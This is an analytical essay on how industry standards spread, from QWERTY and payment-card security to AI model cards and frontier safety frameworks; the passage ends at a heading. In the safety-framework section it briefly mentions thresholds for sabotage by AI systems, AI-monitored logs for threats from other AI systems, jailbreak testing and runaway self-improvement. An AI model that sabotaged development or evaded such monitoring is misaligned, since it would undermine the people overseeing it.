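The QWERTY layout dates from the typewriters of the 1870s. The economic historian Paul David made it the best-known example of lock-in, in which people keep using an inferior standard because none of them would gain by being the only one to switch.

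David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) traces the QWERTY layout to early typewriters whose type bars tended to jam. Later typewriters didn't have this problem, but by then typists were learning QWERTY because offices owned QWERTY machines, and offices were buying those machines because typists knew the layout. Hardly anyone switched to the rival layout that August Dvorak patented in 1936, even though David cited US Navy experiments in which the gain in typing speed repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work.

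Liebowitz and Margolis replied in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that the Navy's experiments were badly controlled and that Dvorak had probably been involved in them. They preferred a 1956 study for the US General Services Administration, which found no advantage in retraining typists on Dvorak's layout. If the layout was hardly better, keeping QWERTY was sensible. More generally, they argue that markets usually settle on the best available technology when the benefit of changing exceeds the cost.

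Liebowitz and Margolis have the stronger argument about keyboards. Anyone with a modern computer can switch to Dvorak's layout in its settings, without waiting for anyone else, but few people do. The mechanism could still be real even if keyboards are a poor example of it. Farrell and Simcoe point out that a proper test would need something like a random early lead for one technology in a market where one was clearly better.

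Theory narrows the dispute by showing when lock-in can occur. *Compatibility Standards and the Market for Telecommunications Services* (Besen and Saloner, 1988) reviews a model in which firms decide in turn whether to move to a new standard. If all of them prefer it and all know this, they switch. The last firm will switch once the others have. The second-last firm knows this, so it will switch once those before it have, and the same reasoning applies back to the first firm. Lock-in becomes possible when firms don't know one another's preferences, because each may wait to see whether another is keener to switch.

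Talking solves this problem if every firm wants to switch. If preferences differ, talking can make it worse, since a firm that is only slightly reluctant has a reason to exaggerate its reluctance. An industry committee meant to overcome inertia can therefore increase it.

### Which lessons carry over to safety

#### Speed

An AI developer about to release a model needs a test procedure now, much as companies in the 1980s needed to connect their networks before OSI was ready. So a workable published procedure has a large advantage over a better one still in committee.

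Committees can reduce this disadvantage by starting before firms have built their operations around rival designs. Farrell and Simcoe cite research showing that delays at the IETF grew as the internet became a commercial platform. But companies contribute little when they see no commercial opportunity, so universities and government laboratories have to do much of the early work.

Publishing something people can run also helps. Saloner describes the Open Software Foundation, a group of computer companies that planned in 1988 to issue working code instead of only a written specification. Code leaves less doubt about what the standard is. A shared program for testing AI models would have the same advantage over a paragraph requiring "adequate" tests.

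#### Installed base

A safety practice also acquires an installed base, much of it inside the firms. Staff learn the procedure, contracts refer to it, and results from earlier models become the baseline for later ones. A firm that changes its tests loses some of its ability to compare new models with old ones. This loss discourages switching, but it is smaller than the one Betamax owners faced, since nobody else's product stops working.

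#### Lock-in of a weak early version

A weak first version can last for two reasons, which call for different remedies. The robots.txt format has no way to state a price, and one website can't fix that by adding a line that crawlers don't read. Website owners and crawler operators would have to change together, which resembles David's account of QWERTY. If they all wanted the change, a meeting might be enough.

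A weak safety test is different, because any firm can make its own test stricter without losing compatibility with anyone. If a firm doesn't, it is probably free riding, as in game B, and a meeting won't remove its incentive to do so.

#### Agreements that firms have no reason to keep

Besen and Saloner describe an agreement on a compatibility standard as self-enforcing when the firms want much the same thing, because no firm gains by being the only one to leave. This is why standards bodies can work without the power to punish. Saloner also argues that consensus, although slow, guarantees that the affected firms will be willing to implement the result.

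That confidence doesn't extend to a practice that works like game B, where each firm gains by quitting no matter what the others do. A committee could still be more likely than the market to produce an agreement, as in Farrell and Saloner's model, but the firms could sign it sincerely and then fail to follow it.

#### Buyers who don't choose between practices

A household buying a video recorder in 1980 had to choose a format, which affected the films it could watch, and buyers feared choosing the wrong one. Farrell and Simcoe cite evidence that the announcement of Divx, a rival disc format, temporarily slowed sales of DVD players. Besen and Saloner explain that such fears push sellers to agree on a standard, because a firm may accept one it dislikes if it would otherwise sell nothing.

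Buyers of AI models mainly compare capability and price. Each model comes with its developer's safety practice, so a buyer can't combine one company's model with another company's tests. Few buyers would delay a purchase because two developers define a dangerous capability differently. Rival safety practices can therefore coexist for years without the market settling on one. Provenance labels, which resemble game A, are an exception.

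In the two-firm example, suppose a clash is worth 2.5 to each firm instead of 0, because each keeps a practice that suits it and loses no customers. A firm now gets at least 2.5 by committing to its own practice and at most 2 by following the other's. Both firms therefore always commit to their own practices and never agree. A committee doesn't help, because neither firm has a reason to give way however long they talk.

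Besen and Saloner sort standards by how much firms want a common standard and how strongly they disagree about which one. VHS and Betamax were a case of conflict, in which firms felt strongly about both. Many safety practices are closer to the opposite case, which Besen and Saloner call "public goods". Firms may not object much to a common standard, but each gains too little to create one, especially when the main beneficiary is the public. Besen and Saloner expect that such standards will usually need government intervention. They also note that when the benefits are unequal, the firms with the most to gain may pay for the standard and let the smaller ones free ride.

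## When a dominant firm sets the practice

A firm with a lot to gain from a shared practice may pay for it, and if the firm is dominant, others may adopt the practice because that firm did. People call this leadership, a word that covers both imposition and imitation. In imposition, a gatekeeper makes the practice a condition of access. In imitation, firms choose to copy one they admire or envy. The number of adopters can be the same in both cases, but a firm that stops complying risks losing access only when the practice was imposed.

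### Three pressures towards sameness

In *The iron cage revisited*, first published in 1983, the sociologists DiMaggio and Powell (2000) asked why organisations in the same field grow alike even as their managers try to change them. They identified three pressures. Coercion comes from the state and from organisations that a firm depends on. Imitation occurs when a firm doesn't know what works and copies one that seems successful. Professional norms spread as people with the same training move between employers.

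DiMaggio and Powell expected coercion to be stronger where firms depend on one source for something vital, and imitation to be stronger where goals are vague and the technology is poorly understood. AI safety fits the conditions for imitation well, since nobody has a settled way to show that a model is safe. But their theory explains why firms become similar, not whether they become safer.

Suppose one firm in the ten-firm games is so important that its adoption is worth 5 to others instead of 1. In game A, the next firm then gets 2 − 6 + 5 = 1 by adopting and 0 by staying out, so the leader's example alone tips the industry. In game B, the next firm also gets 1 by adopting, but it gets 5 by staying out, so the gain from free riding is still 4. A gatekeeper can change that gain, because losing access may reduce a firm's payoff by far more than 4.

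### Payment cards

When thieves steal card numbers from a shop, much of the loss falls on banks and other shops, so card security is close to game B. In December 2004, the big card networks combined their separate security rules for merchants into the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). It has twelve main requirements, such as encrypting card numbers sent over public networks. In September 2006, American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard and Visa set up a council to maintain the standard.

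The council writes the standard, and the networks enforce it through a chain of contracts. Each network sets rules for the banks that process merchants' card payments, and the banks put the standard into their contracts with merchants. If a merchant doesn't meet the standard, the network can fine the bank, which passes the fine on to the merchant. The merchant can eventually lose the ability to take cards. The largest merchants need a yearly assessment, while most small ones assess themselves with a questionnaire.

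The networks used this power early. In June 2005, news broke that intruders had exposed about 40 million card accounts at CardSystems Solutions, a US payment processor. The company had kept unencrypted data that its contracts required it to delete. Visa and American Express dropped it as a processor, and another company had bought it by the end of the year.

Smaller penalties were enough for merchants. In December 2006, Visa announced that it would fine banks $5,000 to $25,000 a month for each large merchant that missed a 2007 deadline for proving compliance. By Visa's count, the compliant share of the largest US merchants rose from a little over a third to about three-quarters by the end of 2007. Visa also offered up to $20 million in rewards, which may explain part of the increase.

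A company can prove that it complies with a standard without being secure. The US retailer Target passed its assessment in September 2013, and within three months thieves had taken 40 million card numbers from it. The card networks also helped decide whose weaknesses to address first. They had been pressing US merchants to guard card numbers for about a decade before October 2015, when they gave US shops and banks a strong financial reason to switch to chip cards, which are much harder to copy.

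### Web encryption

Encryption between a browser and a website stops others on the network from reading or altering a page. In 2015, fewer than half of the pages people loaded in Google's Chrome used it. Encryption requires a certificate, a digital document that proves to the browser that the site is genuine, and many site owners saw no reason to get one for pages that held nothing secret.

Google increased the pressure on websites to encrypt in stages. In January 2017, Chrome began to label unencrypted pages "Not secure" if they asked for a password or card number. In October it extended the label to unencrypted pages where a visitor typed anything, and in July 2018 to all unencrypted pages. By 2020, at least 95% of page loads in Chrome were encrypted, partly because encrypting a site had become almost free. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate issuer, had opened to the public in December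 2015 with free certificates and software to install them.

Browser makers have a harsher power over the companies that issue certificates. Each browser relies on a list of trusted issuers and shows a full-page warning for a certificate from anyone else. In 2011, an intruder used the Dutch issuer DigiNotar to create false certificates for Google and other sites. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and it was bankrupt within a month. In 2017, Google decided to phase out trust in Symantec's certificates, even though it was one of the largest issuers, because it had supervised its partners poorly. Symantec sold its certificate business to a rival.

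Browser makers and issuers also meet in the CA/Browser Forum, which votes on shared rules. In September 2019, most issuers voted down a proposal to cut the maximum life of a certificate from 825 days to about 13 months. Five months later, Apple announced that its Safari browser would reject certificates issued from 1 September 2020 if they exceeded the proposed limit, and the issuers complied. This resembles the hybrid in Farrell and Saloner's model, where a firm can leave the talks and commit to its own choice. The issuers could not counter with a commitment of their own, because websites have little use for a certificate that Safari rejects.

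Browsers can verify compliance better than card networks can. Chrome checks every site on every visit, whereas a card network relies on an assessor's yearly visit or the merchant's self-assessment.

### How model cards spread by imitation

The model card began as a proposal that no gatekeeper enforced. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and seven colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed that developers publish a page or two with each trained model. The card would explain what the model was for and how well it worked for different groups of people, for example by age or skin type. Developers of larger models then expanded the idea into the system card, which is released with a model and describes its tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, published in March 2023, was about 60 pages long.

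Most frontier developers now publish something similar. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a guide to what developers disclose, covers 28 models released between April 2025 and September 2026 by nine developers, including China's Moonshot AI and DeepSeek.

#### Late and missing cards

The reactions to missing cards show that people had come to expect them. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one in March 2025. A spokesperson said on 2 April that a card was "forthcoming", but Fortune (2025) reported that there was still none a week later. Critics pointed out that Google had promised governments such disclosures. When a six-page card appeared, Fortune quoted a governance expert who called its safety information "meager". Google denied that it had broken its commitments.

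Three months later, Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) released Grok 4 without "an industry-standard safety report" (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*). Researchers at two rival companies objected publicly. According to Futurism's *Ring The Alarm*, Boaz Barak of OpenAI named Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek as developers that customarily publish cards, and Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the omission "reckless". This was professional pressure in DiMaggio and Powell's sense, because both researchers were defending a standard of their profession.

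SpaceXAI has published its model cards more promptly since then. Grok 4's short card came out about six weeks after launch. Grok 4.5 launched on 8 July 2026, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and Handy AI's *Model Drop* noted that it had no card. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) is dated six days later. Its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) is dated 12 August, which is also the model's EU release date in SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026). Embarrassment may be the reason, but California and the European Union had also passed transparency laws for AI developers by then.

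#### What happened to the contents

The cards have grown much longer and less alike. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, gathered 22 model and system cards and found that the system cards averaged about 30,700 words. Some cards concentrate on safety tests and others on capability scores. Even when two developers report the same test, they may have run different versions of it or given their models different tools, so readers can't compare the results directly.

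SpaceXAI states in both its 2026 cards that their "primary purpose" is to detail what the model can do. Going by the tables of contents, the Grok 4.5 card has about 14 pages on coding, office work and other abilities, and 8 on safety topics. For Grok 4.6 the figures are 21 and 12. SpaceXAI expanded its safety reporting, but the cards are still far from being documents meant mainly to warn users about a model's limits.

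Google has made some of its model cards more informative and others less so. Google DeepMind says its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) contains more essential information than earlier cards. Its *Gemini 3.5 Flash* card, however, refers readers to the card for an older model, Gemini 3 Flash, for known limitations and acceptable use.

Some people are trying to make disclosures more alike. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil-society groups, has published recommendations on what developers should disclose. In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) discuss these recommendations and ask how companies can make their reports more consistent and comparable. Wallace works for Partnership on AI and Allison-Hope counts it as a client, so they are advocating for the project as well as describing it.

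Even an uneven system card gives outsiders specific claims to dispute. Fortune (2026) reported that when a watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework with GPT-5.3-Codex, the company relied on that model's system card in its defence.

#### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The best measure of what developers disclose, in cards and elsewhere, is an annual index by researchers at Stanford and other universities. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Of these, 34 cover the resources behind a model, such as data and computing power; 30 cover the model itself; and 36 cover its use after release. The researchers asked companies to report on themselves, and collected public information on the six that didn't, including Anthropic and xAI.

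The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Most companies disclosed that they had tested for capabilities and risks, but often without enough detail for anyone else to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, which matters because a model can do well on questions it has already seen in training.

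The average transparency score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell sharply in 2025, partly because the method changed. The researchers rewrote the indicators for 2025, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) confirms that they made several of them harder to satisfy. The researchers also scored companies that had sent no report, while every company scored in 2024 had sent one.

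Rankings within each year are safer to compare. Among the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 but last and second-last in 2025. Some companies also stopped disclosing information they had disclosed before. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs published how much computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not, though its overall score was among the highest.

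### "If the leading lab adopts it, the rest will follow"

People who want a safety practice to spread often hope to persuade one leading developer and have the others copy it. This works only if rivals can see, copy and afford the practice, and are rewarded for adopting it or penalised for refusing. System cards are a favourable test of this approach because developers publish them.

#### Can rivals see it?

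Rivals can see that a card exists, what topics it covers and which results the developer chose to report. Like buyers, they can't judge the testing itself, or tell whether a bad result would have delayed the release. Other practices are even harder to observe. A company that protects its model weights well has good reason to keep the details secret, so a rival that wanted to copy its security would have little information to work from.

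#### Can rivals copy it?

Any developer can copy the headings of a dominant firm's model card, but the work described under them may depend on people or data that the developer lacks. In November 2026, OpenAI published a model card for a program that detects images of child sexual abuse. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, explain that OpenAI could train and evaluate the program on past cases only because a partnership with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children gave the company access to restricted data. Another developer would need a similar partner to do the same.

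Copying also tends to make a practice less precise, because each developer imitates what it takes to be the point of the original and nobody has the authority to correct misreadings. The differences that Campsie and colleagues found are a natural result.

#### Can rivals afford it?

Money is a minor obstacle for the largest developers. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 reports more than 5,000 hours of testing by over 400 outside experts, according to The AI Downside's blog post *What an AI Model Card Actually Tells You* (2026). At an assumed $200 an hour, that testing would cost about $1 million, which is small compared with the cost of building a frontier model but not small for a start-up.

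Delay is a greater burden. A developer that finishes its tests and card before launch may reach customers weeks after one that launches first and writes the card later. Google and xAI both chose to launch first in 2025.

#### Does anything reward or require it?

The argument is weakest here, because honest disclosure can hurt the company that makes it. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, OpenAI's child-safety card shows that the program's main signal caught about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. Competing programs may be no better, but their makers publish no such figures. Rodriguez and colleagues say these makers have been reluctant to go first, and that companies fear criticism and even liability. OpenAI has now gone first, so its competitors' response will be a fair test of whether they imitate it.

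Business customers may reward transparency somewhat. In the Transparency Index, the three highest scorers (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) all sell mainly to businesses, which may ask more questions before they buy. But 13 companies are too few to rule out other explanations, such as smaller firms' need for attention.

The five companies in the index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading developers, all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a low rank but have little incentive to seek a high one. Imitation in this case seems to set a minimum standard. Firms do enough to avoid standing out, but few follow a firm that scores far above the minimum, such as IBM.

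Companies that fall short of the minimum standard face a mild penalty. SpaceXAI published its model card for Grok 4.5 late, but the card lists OpenRouter, Vercel, Cloudflare, Snowflake and Databricks among the services that carried the model, so the delay evidently didn't stop them from offering it.

It is therefore reasonable to hope that other firms will imitate a leader's practice when it is visible and takes few resources. Imitation also helped the first frontier safety frameworks spread. But hoping for imitation is a poor basis for safety work that takes many resources. Imitation also depends on the leader's continued commitment, because rivals can copy a lapse more easily than a practice. Model cards came largely from Google, yet six years later Google was late in publishing one of its own.

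### Who could be a gatekeeper for AI safety

The card networks and browser makers controlled something with no good substitute and could check compliance. They also stood to lose from the harm themselves, since fraud discourages card use and an unsafe web discourages browsing. Each possible gatekeeper for AI lacks at least one of these advantages.

| Possible gatekeeper | What it controls | What it has required so far | How a developer could avoid it |
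|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google | Computing power and a route to business customers | Mostly rules against illegal or harmful uses | Use another provider or its own data centres |
| App stores | Apps on most phones | Rules on apps' content and use of personal data | Offer the model through a website |
| Chip suppliers, above all Nvidia | The hardware for training and running models | No known safety tests as a condition of sale | Use chips it already owns, rent them, or buy from another maker |
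| Large customers, including governments | Revenue and reputation | Security terms in contracts, and in two cases limits on early access | Sell to someone else |

#### Cloud providers and chip suppliers

Cloud providers are the most obvious candidates to set a safety practice that AI developers follow. They already review the models they offer to customers, and they could require a complete system card or an outside test before listing one. But they are hardly neutral, since Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and all three build models themselves. A provider that excluded a rival's model on safety grounds would have to convince competition authorities that safety was the real reason. Cloud providers also bear little of the harm if a model they host helps someone attack a third party.

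Nvidia has more control over a scarce resource, chips, but it sells them long before anyone knows which models they will train. It would need a way to monitor its customers for years after the sale, and it would lose revenue each time it refused a customer.

#### App stores

App stores refuse some products, and they have begun to write rules for AI. Google Play requires apps that generate content with AI to let users report offensive output. Apple requires apps to get permission before they share personal data with an outside AI company. These rules cover things a reviewer can see in an app. A reviewer can't tell from using an app whether the developer tested the model's ability to help with biological weapons. The most serious misuse may also come through developer interfaces, which app stores don't review.

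#### Governments

The US government has come closest to acting as a gatekeeper for frontier models. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the government's request, to allow time to assess its capabilities, and released it to the public on 9 July 2026. The government had earlier directed Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of their cyber capabilities. No cloud provider or app store is known to have restricted or delayed access to a model in this way over a missing safety test. But the government's decisions concerned particular models, so a company can't prepare for them as it can for twelve published requirements. The government also has powers that ordinary customers lack, so its success is weak evidence of what a large bank or hospital chain could demand.

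#### Downloadable models

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, limit the power of all these gatekeepers. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the best open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones, on average. If gatekeepers blocked every closed model with a certain dangerous capability, a determined user might have to wait only about four months for a downloadable model with the same capability. Mozilla favours open models, but its estimate is close to one from the research group Epoch AI.

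Hosting companies could still require safeguards on the largest open-weight models, because these models need expensive hardware and most people use them through a host. Those safeguards wouldn't reach someone who runs a copy on private machines, and the developer can't recall a copy once it has spread.

The sites that distribute weights could act before anyone has a copy. Hugging Face, the best-known of them, gives every model a page with a space for a model card, but developers can leave it empty. If it refused models without cards, many more developers would probably write them, since most want their models to be where users look. A developer that objected could still release its model elsewhere. In 2023 the French company Mistral released a model without a hosting site, by posting a link for file-sharing software.

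## Frontier safety frameworks and how they spread

Twelve companies had published a frontier safety framework by December 2025, little more than two years after the first appeared, although no cloud provider, chip supplier or app store is known to require one. Outside experts, rival companies and governments all encouraged companies to publish frameworks, but at different times, so the dates help show which of them mattered most.

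### How a framework works

In a frontier safety framework, a developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model turns out to be capable of something dangerous. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July 2026, sets four thresholds for such capabilities. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns sabotage by AI systems, and the fourth concerns AI that automates research and development (R&D). Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met the R&D threshold.

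Anthropic would meet the R&D threshold if it had a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubled, probably because AI was doing much of the research. In the policy's example of a doubling, computing power and efficiency each normally triple in a year, for a combined gain of 9 times. At double the pace, a year would bring two such gains, which multiply to 81 times.

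No single test can detect a doubling in the pace of progress. Anthropic compares the pace with what it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest pace it has sustained without that help over at least three generations of models. It then judges whether automation plausibly explains a large part of the difference, since more staff or chips could also explain it. It also asks whether the trend, if it continued, would speed up progress further.

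The policy lists two sets of safeguards for this threshold. Anthropic promises the first set whatever its rivals do:

- ambitious research projects on security
- logs of all critical AI development work, which AI searches for threats from staff or from other AI systems
- systematic tests of how its Claude models behave
- an internal team that finds more jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) than the outsiders it pays to look for them
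- public reports on all of this, with outside review

The second set, recommended for the whole industry, is much more demanding. A developer should be able to argue convincingly that even a state-backed team couldn't steal the model or misuse it catastrophically, and that even its own chief executive couldn't get around the rules. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following these recommendations on its own.

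Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report that assesses its models against the thresholds. The company's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development should continue. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint board members, receive the report. They have to approve it if the decision depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose much of the same risk anyway.

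The chief executive and the same officer also propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. So the people who would have to delay a launch because of a threshold can propose moving that threshold, though they have to publish each change.

Other frameworks mostly follow the same sequence, often with simpler thresholds. Under OpenAI's framework, for example, a model that could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat needs safeguards before release.

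### How the idea spread

#### From one company to three

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea of a frontier safety framework in 2023, according to its report *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic published the first one that September. METR, then called ARC Evals, had already tested early models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Anthropic thanked it for its help with the framework. Anthropic had no rival's framework to copy, so this step was mostly due to an expert network.

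The UK government applied the first public pressure. Before its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, it asked leading developers to publish their safety policies and issued a list of good practices that included "responsible capability scaling", another name for safety frameworks. Companies including Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI responded within weeks, mainly by describing what they already did. Only Anthropic had a finished framework, and OpenAI said it was working on one.

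OpenAI released a first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind released its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Both resembled Anthropic's in structure, which suggests imitation. But the three companies also drew on the same small group of specialists, and several of Anthropic's founders had come from OpenAI, so similar documents might have appeared without any copying. Google DeepMind probably timed its release for the next summit, in Seoul, which began four days later.

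Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), gives imitation more credit in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He describes a "Race to the Top" in which Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them. He writes that once a few recruits have done so, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. Amodei has an obvious interest in this account, and he doesn't say how often this happened with frameworks. But his account fits the earlier argument that hiring can penalise firms without a practice, at least when recruits can see whether a firm has it, as they can with a published framework.

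#### The Seoul commitments

At the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments had organised. The companies promised to publish frameworks before the following summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each would define the level of risk it considered intolerable and explain how it would stay below that level, in the extreme case by not developing or deploying a model at all. Four more companies signed later.

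| | On METR's December 2025 list of published frameworks | Not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Signed in Seoul | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |
| Signed later | Magic, NVIDIA | 01.AI, MiniMax |

The deadline had a visible effect. Only five of the twelve companies had published by the end of 2024. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reported that the number more than doubled in 2025. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, G42 and Cohere all published in February, the month of the Paris summit. xAI issued a draft that month and a final version in August. Companies merely copying one another would have had no reason to publish in the same month.

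Governments therefore did the most to spread frameworks from a few companies to twelve, though they relied on a format that experts and early adopters had already developed. All twelve companies had signed the commitments, but eight other signatories still had no framework on METR's list ten months after the deadline and faced no obvious penalty. California and the European Union have since brought in laws that require frameworks from some developers. These laws have probably increased the total, but a framework published under them is weaker evidence of a voluntary norm.

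#### Chinese developers

Three of the eight signatories missing from METR's list, Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI, are Chinese. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu, signed a separate set of AI Safety Commitments organised by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a Chinese industry body with close government ties. They promised to set up safety teams, try to break their own models' safeguards, protect data and infrastructure, be more transparent and study the risks of advanced AI. Much of this overlaps with the Seoul text, but the Chinese commitments contain no capability thresholds and no promise to stop.

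Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed developer, went further in July 2025 when it and Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, published a framework with "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that a model must not cross. An expert network again seems to have spread the idea. Kwan Yee Ng, a Concordia AI researcher, helped write the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) alongside specialists from Britain, the United States and elsewhere. The big Chinese commercial developers, which compete most directly with American ones, have been slower to adopt such frameworks.

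### How alike the frameworks are

METR compared the twelve frameworks on nine elements:

| Element | Frameworks that include it | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for released models | 12 | None |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 | None |
| A plan to update the framework | 12 | None |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
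| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
| When and how often to test | 9 | Cohere, NVIDIA, xAI |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Tests that try to bring out a model's full capability | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |

Six frameworks contain all nine elements: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42. Cohere's contains four. Every company promises to update its framework, but fewer include the elements that would burden a developer most, such as halting development.

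The frameworks also differ within each element. The three largest American developers all have a threshold for help with biological weapons, but OpenAI compares its model with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind with a world without generative AI. Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. If a rival had already released an equally helpful model, the same model could cross OpenAI's threshold, because the 2021 baseline is fixed, but not Meta's, because the model would no longer be unique.

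The companies also disagree about which dangers belong in a framework. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a separate category in April 2025. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation.

#### What the frameworks commit companies to

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) graded the twelve documents on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. The median was 18%.

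The researchers acknowledge that low scores may be natural for a young industry, since other industries have had decades of practice. So they also calculated that a company adopting the best existing practice from any competitor on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

| Area | Median | Best existing practice | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% | 55 |
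| Safeguards | 21% | 54% | 33 |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% | 31 |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% | 22 |

The gap is evidence that companies did not closely imitate one another. Every clause behind the 54% was public, so companies could have copied the wording. The gap is also largest in governance, where firms could have borrowed well-known arrangements from other industries. For example, Anthropic scored 75% on having an executive in charge of risk, while the median company scored 0%. Seven companies scored 0% on internal audits. Companies seem to have copied the headings in one another's frameworks more than the commitments, much as they did with model cards.

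Vague wording was a problem across the frameworks. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when describing major decisions, including whether to pause. Stelling and colleagues conclude that an outsider would struggle to predict what a company would do or tell whether it had kept its commitments.

They also caution that the documents may not match what companies do internally, and that the grades reflect whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. A careful company with a short framework could therefore score lower than a careless one that promises a lot. The grades are a better guide to which commitments outsiders can hold a company to than to how safe the company is.

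### What the revisions changed

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of its revisions and the reasons for them, which makes its policy the easiest to follow over time. The log begins with some small failures from the policy's first year, when Anthropic finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline and left some standard techniques out of others. In October 2024, it extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. That may be true, but the extension was also convenient for a company that had missed its deadline.

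The main changes since then have gone in both directions.

| Version | What became looser | What became tighter |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1, March 2025 | No more promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance | A new weapons threshold, and two R&D thresholds instead of one |
| 2.2, May 2025 | The security standard then in preparation no longer covered sophisticated insiders | Nothing |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No more unconditional promise to pause | Regular Risk Reports and public safety goals |
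| 3.2, April 2026 | Nothing | The trust can demand an outside review and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Fully unredacted reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all regular staff | Anthropic must disclose that it has redacted something |

Version 2.2 shows how hard it is to judge a revision from outside. Anthropic reasoned that few employees could steal a model, and that the most serious biological threat came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards. The argument is sensible, but Anthropic made the change eight days before it first applied the standard to a model, Claude Opus 4, so it also looks as though Anthropic weakened the standard just before having to meet it.

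Version 3.4 also clarified the R&D threshold. Anthropic would not consider it met if AI contributed a great deal but only made up for slower progress from other sources, leaving the overall pace unchanged. The company says it wants the threshold to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, and admits that this has proved hard to define.

#### The end of the promise to pause

The largest change came in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had originally committed to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, and that version 3.0 dropped this commitment. In Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive explained that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

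Anthropic calls this a collective action problem in the new policy. In terms of game B, the ten-firm prisoner's dilemma, it stopped promising to be the lone adopter that loses 4. It also argued that the public would lose, because careless developers would set the pace of development while a careful one stopped. Anthropic concedes in the current version that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before the promise had been tested.

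An Anthropic insider defends the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The post says the policy had always allowed the company to withdraw key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones, though readers could easily get the impression that the policy was binding. A critical post, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, counts the change as an abandoned commitment and asks whether Anthropic had benefited from people relying on that commitment.

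The defence is correct about the text, but it means the original promise was weaker than it seemed. A commitment that a company can withdraw from when competition gets difficult mainly constrains it when competition is easy. The critic's question also matters to anyone who hopes that companies will copy a leader, because rivals who matched Anthropic's pledge in 2024 would have matched one that Anthropic no longer makes.

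### When a rival releases first

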